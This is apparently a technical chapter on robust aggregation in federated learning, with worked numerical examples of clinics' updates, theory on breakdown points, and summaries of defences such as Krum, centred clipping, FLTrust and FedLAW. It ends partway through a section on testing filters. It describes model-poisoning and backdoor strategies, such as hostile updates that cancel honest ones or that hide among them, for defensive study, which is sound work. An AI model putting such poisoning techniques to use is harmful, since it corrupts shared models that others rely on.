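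## Combining updates from contributors whose data differ

In federated learning the images stay at the clinics, so the server usually can't send them to a specialist for relabeling. It receives only the clinics' updates, which it can combine with a robust aggregation rule instead of an average. Such rules work well when honest contributors send similar updates, but when honest contributors' data differ, a rule may discard an unusual clinic's update along with the hostile ones, and there is a proven limit to how many hostile contributors any rule can withstand.

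### Seven updates and five rules

Suppose seven clinics each send an update of two numbers. The first changes how the model handles common diseases, and the second changes how it handles a rare one.

| Clinic | Update |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary clinics | (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1), (3, 0), (2, 0) |
| One unusual clinic | (2, 6) |
| One hostile clinic | (−12, −6) |

Ideally, the server would use the average of the six honest updates, (2, 1). But the hostile clinic has sent the negative of their sum, so the average of all seven is (0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged.

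In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) defines the standard robust rules using n for the number of contributors and f for the number assumed to be hostile, which is one here.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number separately. The first numbers in order are −12, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and the second are −6, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 6, so the result is (2, 0).
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each number and averages the rest, which gives (1.8, 0). The unusual clinic's 6 goes out with the hostile clinic's −6.
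- Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, here four, and uses only the update with the lowest score. The update (2, 0) scores 4, the other ordinary ones 9, the unusual one 135 and the hostile one 903, so the result is (2, 0).
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, about (1.96, 0.03).
- Centred clipping starts from a reference point, shortens every update's difference from it to at most a radius τ, and moves the point by the average of the shortened differences. From (2, 0) with τ = 2, one step leads to (1.74, 0.17), and further steps settle at (1.66, 0.23).

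All five rules protect the first number. The second should be 1, but they set it between 0 and 0.23, so the model would hardly learn the rare disease. The median of the six honest updates alone would also be (2, 0), so the attack is not the main cause.

Multi-Krum, a variant that averages the n − f updates with the lowest scores, does better. It drops only the hostile update and returns exactly (2, 1), but only because the hostile update is farther from the ordinary ones than the unusual update is.

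### Centred clipping and Huber's loss

The Huber aggregator chooses the point that minimises the sum of Huber's loss over the distances to the updates. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that this aggregator is equivalent to centred clipping. This is because clipping a difference of length r to at most τ multiplies it by min(1, τ/r), which is Huber's weight. At the point where centred clipping settles, the unusual clinic has a weight of about 0.35 and the hostile one about 0.13.

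Huber's approach is very efficient if all honest data come from the same distribution. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* that a Huber-type rule with the usual cut-off of 1.345 keeps 95 per cent of the efficiency of a weighted average in large samples, compared with 63.7 per cent for the median. The median would therefore need about 50 per cent more data to match the Huber-type rule's accuracy.

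The radius is hard to choose when honest data differ. A radius of 7 gives the unusual clinic its full weight, but it also increases the hostile clinic's pull from 2 to 7. The result, (0.96, 0.48), is farther from the honest average than the result with the smaller radius.

Wang and colleagues worked out how large this bias is. Let δ be the hostile share, and let V be the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. If the hostile updates all lie in the same direction and the server sets the radius by a formula that depends on δ and V, the squared error is

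V δ/(1 − 2δ)

as long as δ is not too large. With 10 per cent hostile contributors this is V/8, and with 25 per cent it is V/2. More heterogeneity and more attackers both increase the bias, which then builds up from round to round.

Their remedy is a truncated quadratic loss, which equals r²/2 up to the radius and stays constant beyond it, so each update gets a weight of either one or zero. With a radius of 7, this rule includes the unusual update, excludes the hostile one and returns exactly (2, 1). With a radius of 2, it excludes both and returns (2, 0).

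V is unknown in practice, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the median absolute deviation of each coordinate. For the seven updates, starting from the median, their formula gives a radius of about 2.4, and the unusual clinic gets no weight. Huber's rule would have given it some, so the choice between the two rules resembles the earlier one between Huber's weights and Tukey's biweight.

In one of the experiments that show where the new loss helps, 20 contributors, five of them hostile, trained a classifier of handwritten digits. Half the training data were sorted by label before distribution, so contributors held different digits. The table gives the accuracy under two of the six attacks and the lowest accuracy across all six.

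| Rule | Greatly enlarged updates | Small shifts in every coordinate | Lowest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 32.3% | 95.9% | 9.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.1% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9% | 94.1% | 87.9% |
| Truncated quadratic | 96.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The truncated loss does far better than Huber's rule against enlarged updates, which it can exclude. Huber's rule does slightly better against small shifts, because the hostile updates stay within the normal range and there is little to exclude.

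### Hostile updates that hide among honest ones

Suppose the hostile clinic sends (2, −5.9) instead of (−12, −6). Its update is now slightly closer to the ordinary ones than the unusual clinic's. Multi-Krum drops the unusual clinic's update and averages the rest. The result is (2, −0.98), which makes the model worse at the rare disease. A truncated loss centred on the ordinary clinics does no better, because any radius that includes the unusual update also includes the hostile one.

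The more parameters a model has, the further an attacker can move it while changing each parameter only slightly. A shift of 0.001 in each of a million parameters has a Euclidean length of 1. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that rules which treat each parameter separately are vulnerable to such shifts, especially when contributors' data differ, because honest contributors' values for each parameter already vary widely.

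Krum's weakness is that it assumes honest updates form one tight cluster. If they form several, Krum may choose from different clusters in different rounds, or choose a hostile update placed between them. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where most contributors held only a few of the ten classes, Krum averaged 26 to 28 per cent accuracy across the attacks, less than coordinate-wise medians.

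### Mixing the updates first

When honest updates differ widely, the server can bring them closer together before it applies an aggregation rule. Bucketing does this by dividing the updates at random into small groups and passing each group's average to the rule. If 100 clinics are grouped in pairs, an unusual clinic's update is usually averaged with an ordinary one, and that average is only half as far from the rest as the unusual update was.

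The drawback is that one hostile clinic can spoil its pair's average. Five hostile clinics could contaminate five of the 50 averages, doubling the hostile share from 5 per cent of clinics to 10 per cent of averages. In the worst case, pairing lowers a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 contributors, the rules withstood at least six hostile contributors without bucketing, but failed with bucketing when more than four were hostile.

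Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the original example, each honest clinic's six closest updates are the six honest ones, so all six of their mixed updates are (2, 1). The hostile clinic's mixed update is (−0.33, −1). The coordinate-wise median of the seven mixed updates is (2, 1), which equals the honest clinics' average, so the rare disease keeps its proper weight.

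If the hostile clinic sends (2, −5.9), however, mixing makes the result worse. Five of the seven mixed updates include the hostile update but not the unusual one, and their average is (2, −0.98). Mixing changes the median from (2, 0) to (2, −0.98).

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When half the data was sorted by label, nearest-neighbour mixing kept accuracy high even if nine of 20 contributors were hostile. When 30 per cent of contributors were hostile and more than 80 per cent of the data was sorted, the rules failed despite the mixing. Mixing also requires the server to compare every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

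### When only a few hospitals take part

Medical collaborations often have far fewer contributors than these experiments. Malkani tested the rules on three medical datasets divided by their real sources, with four to six contributors each. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 contributors to tolerate f attackers, so four hospitals can't use it against even one. Bucketing was impossible with four hospitals, and with six it was possible only against a single attacker.

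Weighting by dataset size can also let one contributor determine the result. In a collection of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53.4 per cent of the training images, so a size-weighted median or geometric median returns that centre's update. When that centre attacked, rules that relied on size weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy because of the attack itself.

Rules that counted every centre equally lost only 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack. They lost another 7.5 to 10.4 points because the largest centre's honest data were missing, which no aggregation rule can repair. Malkani separated the two losses by repeating each run without the attacker.

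The unweighted rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, with 6 per cent of the patients. In the other two collections, the larger contributors tended to send the most unusual updates, so protecting small hospitals would not be enough to protect unusual ones.

### A breakdown point that depends on heterogeneity

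Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how well any algorithm could do when honest data differ. Let L_k be the loss of honest contributor k, and L_H the average loss of all honest contributors. They assume that, for every setting of the model's parameters,

average over honest k of ‖∇L_k − ∇L_H‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H‖²

They call this inequality (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Its left side is the spread of the honest gradients, the quantity V in the Huber calculation. G² limits the spread at the best compromise, where the average honest gradient is zero. B² limits how quickly the spread can grow as the model moves away from that point.

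Earlier theory assumed that a single limit G² bounds the spread of contributors' gradients for all models, which fails even in simple regression. Suppose one contributor's gradient is θ and another's is always zero. Their average is θ/2 and their spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed limit once θ is large enough. The new condition raises the limit by B² times the squared average gradient, so it holds here with G² = 0 and B² = 1.

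Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

where f is now the actual number of hostile contributors. If B is zero, this is the classical breakdown point of one half. Even below the limit, the worst-case excess in the average honest loss is at least

(1/8μ) × G² f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. With 100 contributors and B² = 2, the limit is 25 hostile ones. The factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) rises steeply on the way there:

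| Hostile contributors | Factor if B² = 0 | Factor if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No guarantee possible |

If B² = 2, doubling the number of attackers from 10 to 20 makes the unavoidable error six times as large. With five attackers, B² has little effect, and the error depends mostly on G².

### Two situations with identical updates

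The proof compares two situations in which the server receives identical updates. In a simplified version with the 100 clinics, one parameter governs the rare disease. Five clinics have a loss that is lowest when the parameter is 1, and another five have a loss with the same curvature that is lowest at 0. The other 90 clinics' losses are also lowest at 0 but have one-eighteenth of the curvature.

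Suppose the five clinics that favour 1 are honest specialists and the five that strongly favour 0 are hostile. The average honest loss is then lowest at 5/(5 + 90/18) = 0.5. If the clinics that favour 1 are the hostile ones instead, the best value is 0. The updates are the same in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer. The safest answer is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 either way.

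The full proof widens this gap as far as the assumption allows. G limits how far apart the two preferred values can be, and B limits how much flatter the other contributors' losses can be. Once the hostile share reaches 1/(2 + B²), the other losses can be arbitrarily flat and the preferred values arbitrarily far apart, so the error has no upper limit.

The argument covers every algorithm that relies only on what contributors send, however much computing power it uses. It also covers hostile contributors who follow the training procedure perfectly on invented data, since honest contributors with such data would send the same updates.

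### How close the rules come to the limit

An aggregation rule has a robustness coefficient κ if its squared error is never more than κ times the spread of the honest updates. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with such a rule reaches an average squared gradient of about

κG²/(1 − κB²)

after many steps, provided κB² is below one. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). With that value, the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so the limit on the hostile share can't be improved. No known rule reaches this κ exactly. Nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor, so its guaranteed error grows at the best possible rate, but the guarantee ends at a smaller hostile share.

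Experiments broadly agree with the theory. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest contributors handwritten digits of a single class, then added one to nine hostile contributors that reversed their updates. Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median failed once more than a quarter of contributors were hostile, even with nearest-neighbour mixing.

The limit is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows B² for a real network. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case upper bound on B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L is the largest curvature of any honest contributor's loss. If L is ten times μ, B² could be as high as 18 and the breakdown point as low as 5 per cent, though the true B² may be much smaller.

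More data can reduce B² in some cases. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, analysed linear regression where each contributor's inputs are scaled to have the same spread in every direction. The term that corresponds to B² then shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each contributor uses per round, so enough data removes the need for a strict limit on κ. More data does not remove the error from real differences between the honest contributors' best models.

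Scaling the inputs this way also makes every honest loss equally steep in the long run, which rules out the flat losses in the two-situation proof. The clinics don't meet that assumption, because 90 of them have no images of the rare disease. More images of common diseases wouldn't make those clinics' losses steeper for the parameter that governs the rare disease.

### A trusted set on the server

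*FLTrust* (2020) introduced an aggregation rule for servers that have a small, verified dataset of their own. In each round, the server computes an update from this data and weights each contributor's update by the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It also rescales every contributor's update to the same length as the server's.

A hostile clinic could send (2, −6), the mirror image of the unusual clinic's update, (2, 6). If the trusted set covers only common diseases and gives the update (2, 0), both clinics get a weight of 0.32. If it also includes the rare disease and gives (2, 1), the unusual clinic's weight rises to 0.71 and the hostile clinic's falls to zero.

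*FLTrust* worked in its original tests even when a large share of contributors were hostile. But *XFED* (2026) reports that over-representing one class in the trusted set lowers accuracy when there is no attack and makes attacks more effective.

The server can test each contributor's model on the trusted set instead of comparing directions. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) ranks the models by their loss on that set. It starts with the best model and averages in the next best as long as the loss keeps falling. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers and assumes only that at least one participant is honest in each round.

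In tests with ten contributors, the method did well when the contributors' data differed moderately and badly when they differed strongly. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10 per cent.

| Attack | Moderate differences: FedGreed | Moderate: Multi-Krum | Strong differences: FedGreed | Strong: Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 contributors flip labels | 63.2% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 23.2% |
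| 8 contributors flip labels | 52.5% | 6.3% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| 3 contributors add noise | 63.4% | 63.4% | 10.2% | 23.8% |

A plausible reason for the failure in the last row is that an honest model trained on only a few classes does badly on a trusted set containing all ten, so it may rank no higher than a model full of noise. The shared model then becomes useless to everyone. When the method fails less completely, contributors with specialized data probably suffer first, because their models have high losses on a general test.

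*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that splits contributors into a low-loss and a high-loss group and drops the high-loss group. The reasoning behind the method assumes that honest contributors have similar data, so an honest clinic with unusual data could easily end up in the high-loss group.

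Comparing specialists only with similar contributors can help protect them. In *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026), intermediate servers apply *FLTrust*'s method within groups whose members have similar data. On CIFAR-10, Rassou and Gonzalez report an improvement of more than 50 per cent over *FLTrust* under two attacks. However, each group needs suitable trusted data, which may be hardest to find for a rare disease.

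### Aggregation weights that the server learns

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) introduce FedLAW in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. FedLAW learns the model and the contributors' weights together by minimising the weighted sum of the contributors' losses. The weights sum to one, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero.

In each round, the server first makes a trial step with the current weights and sends the trial model to the contributors, who return their losses and gradients. It then raises the weights of contributors whose gradients agree with the weighted average and lowers the weights of contributors with high losses. Finally, it keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to satisfy the cap.

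Parsa and colleagues tested the method with 200 contributors, up to 40 per cent of them hostile. On CIFAR-10, when contributors' data differed moderately and 40 per cent of contributors flipped labels, the method reached 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.2 per cent for the best other rule. When the data differed strongly and 40 per cent sent reversed gradients, it reached 59.4 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent.

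These gains don't contradict the theoretical limit, because the extra losses and gradients also come from the contributors, and a hostile contributor can report whatever an honest one with different data would. Parsa and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the differences between honest contributors are bounded and that no hostile update is longer than the longest honest one. Its error grows as honest contributors differ more.

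An unusual clinic would be among the first to lose its weight if the model hasn't yet learned its disease. With 100 clinics, s = 95 and t = 1/95, the only choice is which five to exclude. The five unusual clinics have high losses and gradients that agree with few others. If the five hostile clinics report falsely low losses, the five excluded could all be the unusual ones. The experiments were less demanding, because about 20 contributors specialised in each class and none was the only source of any kind of example.

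*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) applies weights within each contributor's data. Contributors tell the server how common each label is in their data, or agree in advance on how much each class should count, and then reweight their own losses to match. This should bring honest contributors' gradients closer together, and it lets hospitals agree to give a rare disease extra weight. But sharing label frequencies reduces privacy and gives attackers something else to falsify. A clinic with no images of the disease also has no examples of it to reweight.

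### A shared core with personal output layers

The limit applies to finding one model for everybody. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) drop that goal in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*. Each contributor trains its own output layer, which turns features into an answer. Contributors share only the layers that compute the features, and the server combines the updates to those layers using a robust rule.

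If the same features suit every clinic, differences between clinics end up mostly in the output layers. Two honest clinics with different labelling conventions can then produce more similar updates for the shared layers, which compute the features. Toso and colleagues proved that the remaining error shrinks as training continues and each contributor uses more examples, and that differences between honest contributors add no lasting error.

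The proof assumes that some set of shared features allows a simple output layer to fit each honest contributor's data, and that training starts close to those features. It also assumes that the share of hostile contributors is small enough and that each contributor has enough data to fit its own output layer.

In the two image experiments, 50 honest and five hostile contributors took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, personal output layers raised average accuracy on the contributors' own test data by 38 to 42 percentage points, to about 88 per cent. Much of that gain may come from an easier task, because each contributor had images of only two classes and a personal layer could learn to choose between those instead of among the common model's ten. On handwritten characters grouped by writer, the gain was 19 to 22 points. For predicting exam scores at 139 schools, with 20 honest and five hostile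 contributors per round, the error fell by 3.5 to 17.7 per cent.

This approach would suit honest disagreements between the clinics about labels, since each clinic could keep its own convention. It would also protect the five specialists from attacks on the output layer, because a hostile clinic's wrong labels would affect only its own output layer. But the ordinary clinics' output layers would not be trained on the rare disease. A patient with the disease who went to one of these clinics would probably be misdiagnosed, even though five other clinics in the collaboration can recognise it.

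## Deciding between a plain average and a robust rule

Robust rules guard against contributors who can send any update, but many bad contributors are more limited. Someone who only labels photographs can teach the model wrong answers, but can't send it an arbitrary update. Against contributors like this, a plain average can be safer than a robust rule if honest contributors' data differ enough from one another.

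### Why wrong labels do limited damage

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study contributors who may have any number of wrong labels but otherwise follow the training procedure exactly. Their result depends on two distances, both measured from the average honest gradient:

- ξ is the distance to the most unusual honest contributor's gradient, so it measures heterogeneity.
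- A is the distance to the farthest mislabelling contributor's gradient, so it measures the disturbance that wrong labels cause.

Softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability, shows why A has a limit. An example's gradient for a class is its input multiplied by p − y, where p is the model's probability for that class, and y is 1 if the label names the class and 0 otherwise. A false label changes y, but p − y stays between −1 and 1, so the gradient's size can't exceed a fixed multiple of the input's size.

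The same limit applies to ξ. When each honest contributor holds a class that nobody else has, ξ is of the same order as the limit, so A can't be much larger than ξ. Peng and colleagues don't prove this for neural networks, but in their measurements A stayed bounded during training, and ξ was close to A when each contributor held one class.

Let δ be the share of contributors with wrong labels. The average of all updates differs from the honest average by δ times the distance between the mislabelling contributors' average and the honest one. That distance is at most A, so the difference is at most δA. A robust rule's error depends on ξ instead, because the rule may discard honest updates that look unusual. Peng and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that doesn't know which contributors are honest cannot guarantee a squared gradient of the honest loss below the order of δ² min(A², ξ²),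 even after long training.

If A and ξ are of the same order, the plain average matches this lower bound for any δ. The table gives the guarantees for that case and their values in units of ξ², treating hidden constants as equal. The FABA rule repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average of those that remain.

| Rule | Order of the error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
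| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9.00 |

The constants are not equal, and the one for the trimmed mean can grow with the number of contributors. The guarantees are also for the worst case. FABA's 9.00 means that a share of 0.3 is close to the limit of its guarantee, not that it does a hundred times worse than averaging in practice. The average matches the lower bound at every δ, but it can still do badly when most of the pool is wrong, because no algorithm can do much with such a pool.

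In the example with one parameter for the rare disease, 95 honest clinics have an average pull of 5/95, or 0.053. If two hostile clinics join them and each pulls the other way by 1, the average falls to 3/97, or 0.031, which is 59 per cent of the correct pull. The median is zero with or without the attack. If five hostile clinics join instead of two, the average is also zero.

### Tests with one mislabelling contributor

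Peng and colleagues trained models with nine honest contributors and one that mislabelled its data. In one attack, the mislabelling contributor changed class number b to 9 − b. In the other, it used the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. They divided the data among contributors in three ways: at random, somewhat unevenly, and with one class per contributor.

With softmax regression on MNIST, averaging was clearly the worst method when the data were identically distributed and the best when each contributor held one class. Between these extremes, the best methods were FABA and LFighter, a defence that groups the gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups. With neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and one class per contributor, averaging was again best and the trimmed mean failed, though no method reached the accuracy achieved without an attack. Averaging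 generally stayed ahead in that setting when two or three of the ten contributors mislabelled their data.

The one-class setting probably favoured averaging. The ten contributors each held one of the ten classes, so the one that mislabelled its images held every training image of its class. No honest contributor could have taught the model that class, so accepting the wrong labels did little harm, while a robust rule risked discarding other classes as well. The hundred clinics are a harder case because the hostile clinics' labels contradict correct labels for the same disease.

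Another experiment, with a small neural network on MNIST, varied both the heterogeneity and the share of the bad contributor's labels that were wrong.

| Differences between contributors | Wrong labels at the bad contributor | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Strong | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
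| Extreme | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Extreme | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

The second row is an exception to the claim in the paper's title. FABA and LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points when every label was wrong and contributors' data differed strongly but not extremely. Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when the data differ enough or when the disturbance from wrong labels is comparable to the differences among honest contributors. Whoever runs the server should try both kinds of rule if they can't tell whether either condition holds.

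### A single unlimited update

The argument for averaging fails if a contributor can send any numbers at all. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that one faulty machine can then skew the average by any amount.

Norm-bounding limits how far hostile contributors can move a plain average. The server shortens any update longer than τ to length τ, then averages. If no honest update is longer than τ, each hostile update is then at most 2τ from the honest average, so a share δ of hostile contributors can move the result by at most 2τδ.

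In the earlier example of seven clinics, the honest average was (2, 1), and the second number governed the rare disease. With τ equal to the length of the unusual clinic's update, about 6.3, the hostile update of (−12, −6) shrinks to (−5.7, −2.8) and the average is (0.91, 0.45). This keeps nearly half of the honest signal for both rare and common diseases, whereas the median keeps the common-disease signal but loses the rare-disease one. If the hostile clinic hides by sending (2, −5.9), the average is (2, 0.01), so the model fails to learn the rare disease. Multi-Krum returns (2, −0.98), which pushes the model in the wrong direction on that disease.

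*Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that, under robust rules, contributors who can send anything can harm a model's performance on new data more than contributors who can only poison their data. Restricting what contributors can send is therefore valuable even when the server uses a robust rule. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let contributors prove facts about their data without revealing the data, could help the server check that inputs are within an allowed range and that contributors followed the training procedure.

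### The cost of protection when nobody attacks

*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that even with no hostile contributors, a robust rule's worst-case error grows with the number of hostile contributors it can tolerate. To see why, suppose all of the hundred clinics are honest, but five unusual ones send 1 and the other 95 send 0, so the correct average is 0.05. A rule with a guarantee against any five hostile contributors has to allow for those five being hostile. The honest updates would then all be 0, and because the guarantee allows an error only in proportion to their spread, the rule has to return 0. The five unusual clinics therefore have no effect on the model, even though they are honest.

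Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to servers that misjudge the number of attackers. Let f be the actual number of hostile contributors among n, and f̂ the number the rule is set to tolerate. If f̂ is at least f, the smallest robustness coefficient κ that any rule can guarantee is

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

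With 100 clinics and no attackers, this is 0.05 for f̂ = 5, 0.25 for f̂ = 20 and 0.67 for f̂ = 40. If f̂ is smaller than f, the rule may have no guarantee, and training can diverge.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 contributors, including hostile ones that sent random noise. Setting f̂ = 0 gives the plain average.

| f̂ | No attackers, data differ strongly | No attackers, data differ slightly | Four attackers, data differ strongly | Four attackers, data differ slightly |
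|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Setting f̂ one too low was disastrous. Setting it three too high lowered performance by less than 2 points when contributors' data differed slightly and by 11 points when it differed strongly. With f̂ = 4 and strongly differing data, the model did better with four attackers than with none, probably because the rule then discarded mostly noise instead of honest data.

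These figures give a rough threshold for when protection is worthwhile, assuming the server expects either four attackers or none and cares only about expected accuracy. With strong differences, setting f̂ = 4 lowers accuracy by 17.1 points if nobody attacks and raises it by 44.6 points otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 28 per cent. With slight differences, the threshold is only about 3 per cent. Noise is a crude attack, though, and a length limit might have contained it with less loss of accuracy.

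The server can change rules during training. NJU MCG's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025), a page from Yang and colleagues' group at Nanjing University, suggests using a robust rule for most of the run and switching to a plain average near the end if all the machines are healthy. This is sensible protection against hardware faults, but a hostile contributor could behave well until the switch.

### How many attackers are realistic

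Research on attacks often assumes that up to a quarter of contributors are hostile, and research on defences assumes up to half. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that these shares made little sense for services with huge numbers of users. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed to control 250 million phones to reach a quarter. The paper considered 0.1 per cent a practical share for contributors who poison their data and 0.01 per cent for those who send harmful updates.

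In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging still worked at those shares, with some loss of accuracy. On handwritten characters, poisoned data reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent, and harmful updates reduced it to 73.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent with poisoned data and to 82.9 per cent with harmful updates. They called averaging highly robust, which seems generous when one contributor in 10,000 can reduce accuracy by 10 points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. Even with 1 per cent of contributors hostile, norm-bounding and other robust rules usually kept the loss below 1 point, and capping the size of each contributor's dataset worked well against poisoned data.

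The study found that in collaborations of up to about 100 organisations, poisoned data was completely ineffective even against a plain average. It also argued that harmful updates were unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Neither point covers open networks of unvetted participants, such as the one that trained Covenant-72B. A single compromised participant also makes up a larger share of a small group, such as 25 per cent when there are four hospitals. The study covered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a plain average is safe against backdoors.

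Later work has weakened the assumption that only a tiny share of contributors will be hostile. An attacker who can register fake devices doesn't need to break into real ones, and *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake contributor for every five genuine ones. Privacy protection can make the problem worse. In systems where contributors add random noise to hide their data, *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) finds serious damage when 10 to 15 per cent of contributors are hostile.

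The evidence for many robust rules is also weaker than it appears. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about 30 per cent tested only on MNIST, which is hard to attack successfully, and 40 per cent used simplistic attacks. The first criticism partly applies to Peng and colleagues, whose most detailed comparison used MNIST.

### Choosing a rule

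The table gives a starting point for each situation. The boundaries are rough judgements based on the theory and the few experiments above. "Examples" means that contributors choose both inputs and labels but can't alter the training procedure. The bound on A also depends on the size of the inputs, so the server should limit input values in those cases.

| Contributors can send | Honest data differ | Expected hostile share | Starting choice |
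|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Slightly | Up to 30% | A robust rule |
| Labels | Strongly | Up to 30% | Try both, including FABA or LFighter |
| Labels | Extremely | Up to 30% | Plain average |
| Examples | Any amount | Below 1% | Plain average with a cap on each contributor's data |
| Examples | Slightly | 1% to 30% | A robust rule with the same cap |
| Examples | Strongly or extremely | 1% to 30% | Plain average with the same cap, and checks on samples of the data |
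| Raw updates | Any amount | Below 1% | Average with a length limit |
| Raw updates | Slightly | 1% to 30% | A robust rule, with f̂ a little above the expected number |
| Raw updates | Strongly or extremely | 1% to 30% | Nearest-neighbour mixing and a robust rule, with separate vetting of unusual contributors |
| Anything | Any amount | Near or above 50% | A trusted set |

The ninth row is the least satisfactory because mixing can make an attack worse, as it did with the seven clinics. If the server can verify the training procedure or train on the examples itself, it can follow one of the rows for examples instead.

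The hundred clinics send images and labels, they differ strongly from one another, and five of them are attackers, so the table suggests a capped average with checks on samples. The cap has no effect here because each clinic holds 1,000 images. The five unusual clinics and the five hostile ones still cancel each other out in the average, so the server should check images of the disputed disease first.

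## Testing whether the weighting protects the model

The people who run a server can't measure how well a weighting rule works on their real contributors, because they don't know which ones are hostile. They first have to test the rule on contributors whose kinds they know, by taking data of known quality and deliberately adding bad contributors.

### Setting up the test

A reasonable test has five steps:

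1. Divide the data realistically. Keep each real hospital's or user's data together if possible. If the division has to be artificial, vary both the amount and the kind of data, and record how strongly the contributors differ.
2. Include careless, unusual and hostile contributors in the same run. A pool of ordinary and hostile contributors can't show whether the rule mistakes specialists for attackers.
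3. Let the attacker know the rule, including any cut-off, and adapt to it.
4. Compare the rule with a plain average, with random removal of the same number of contributors, and with an oracle, which knows who is hostile and removes only them. Then run the rule and the plain average again with no attackers.
5. Repeat everything with different random choices of contributors.

If even the oracle's model does badly on the rare disease, the pool probably has too few good images of it, and a better way of spotting attackers won't help.

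The tester should record at least five results:

- Average accuracy over all test cases.
- Worst-group accuracy, with a separate figure for each rare group.
- Backdoor success, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, minus the same share for a model trained without the attack.
- Loss without attack, which is the plain average's accuracy minus the rule's accuracy when nobody is hostile.
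- The share of unusual contributors wrongly cut. For a rule with graded weights, the equivalent is the fall in their share of the total weight.

### A filter that catches every attacker

Suppose a filter produces these results for the hundred clinics:

| Kind of clinic | Number | Flagged | Share flagged | Left in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Careless | 10 | 4 | 40% | 6 |
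| Unusual | 5 | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| Ordinary | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 78 |
| All | 100 | 14 | 14% | 86 |

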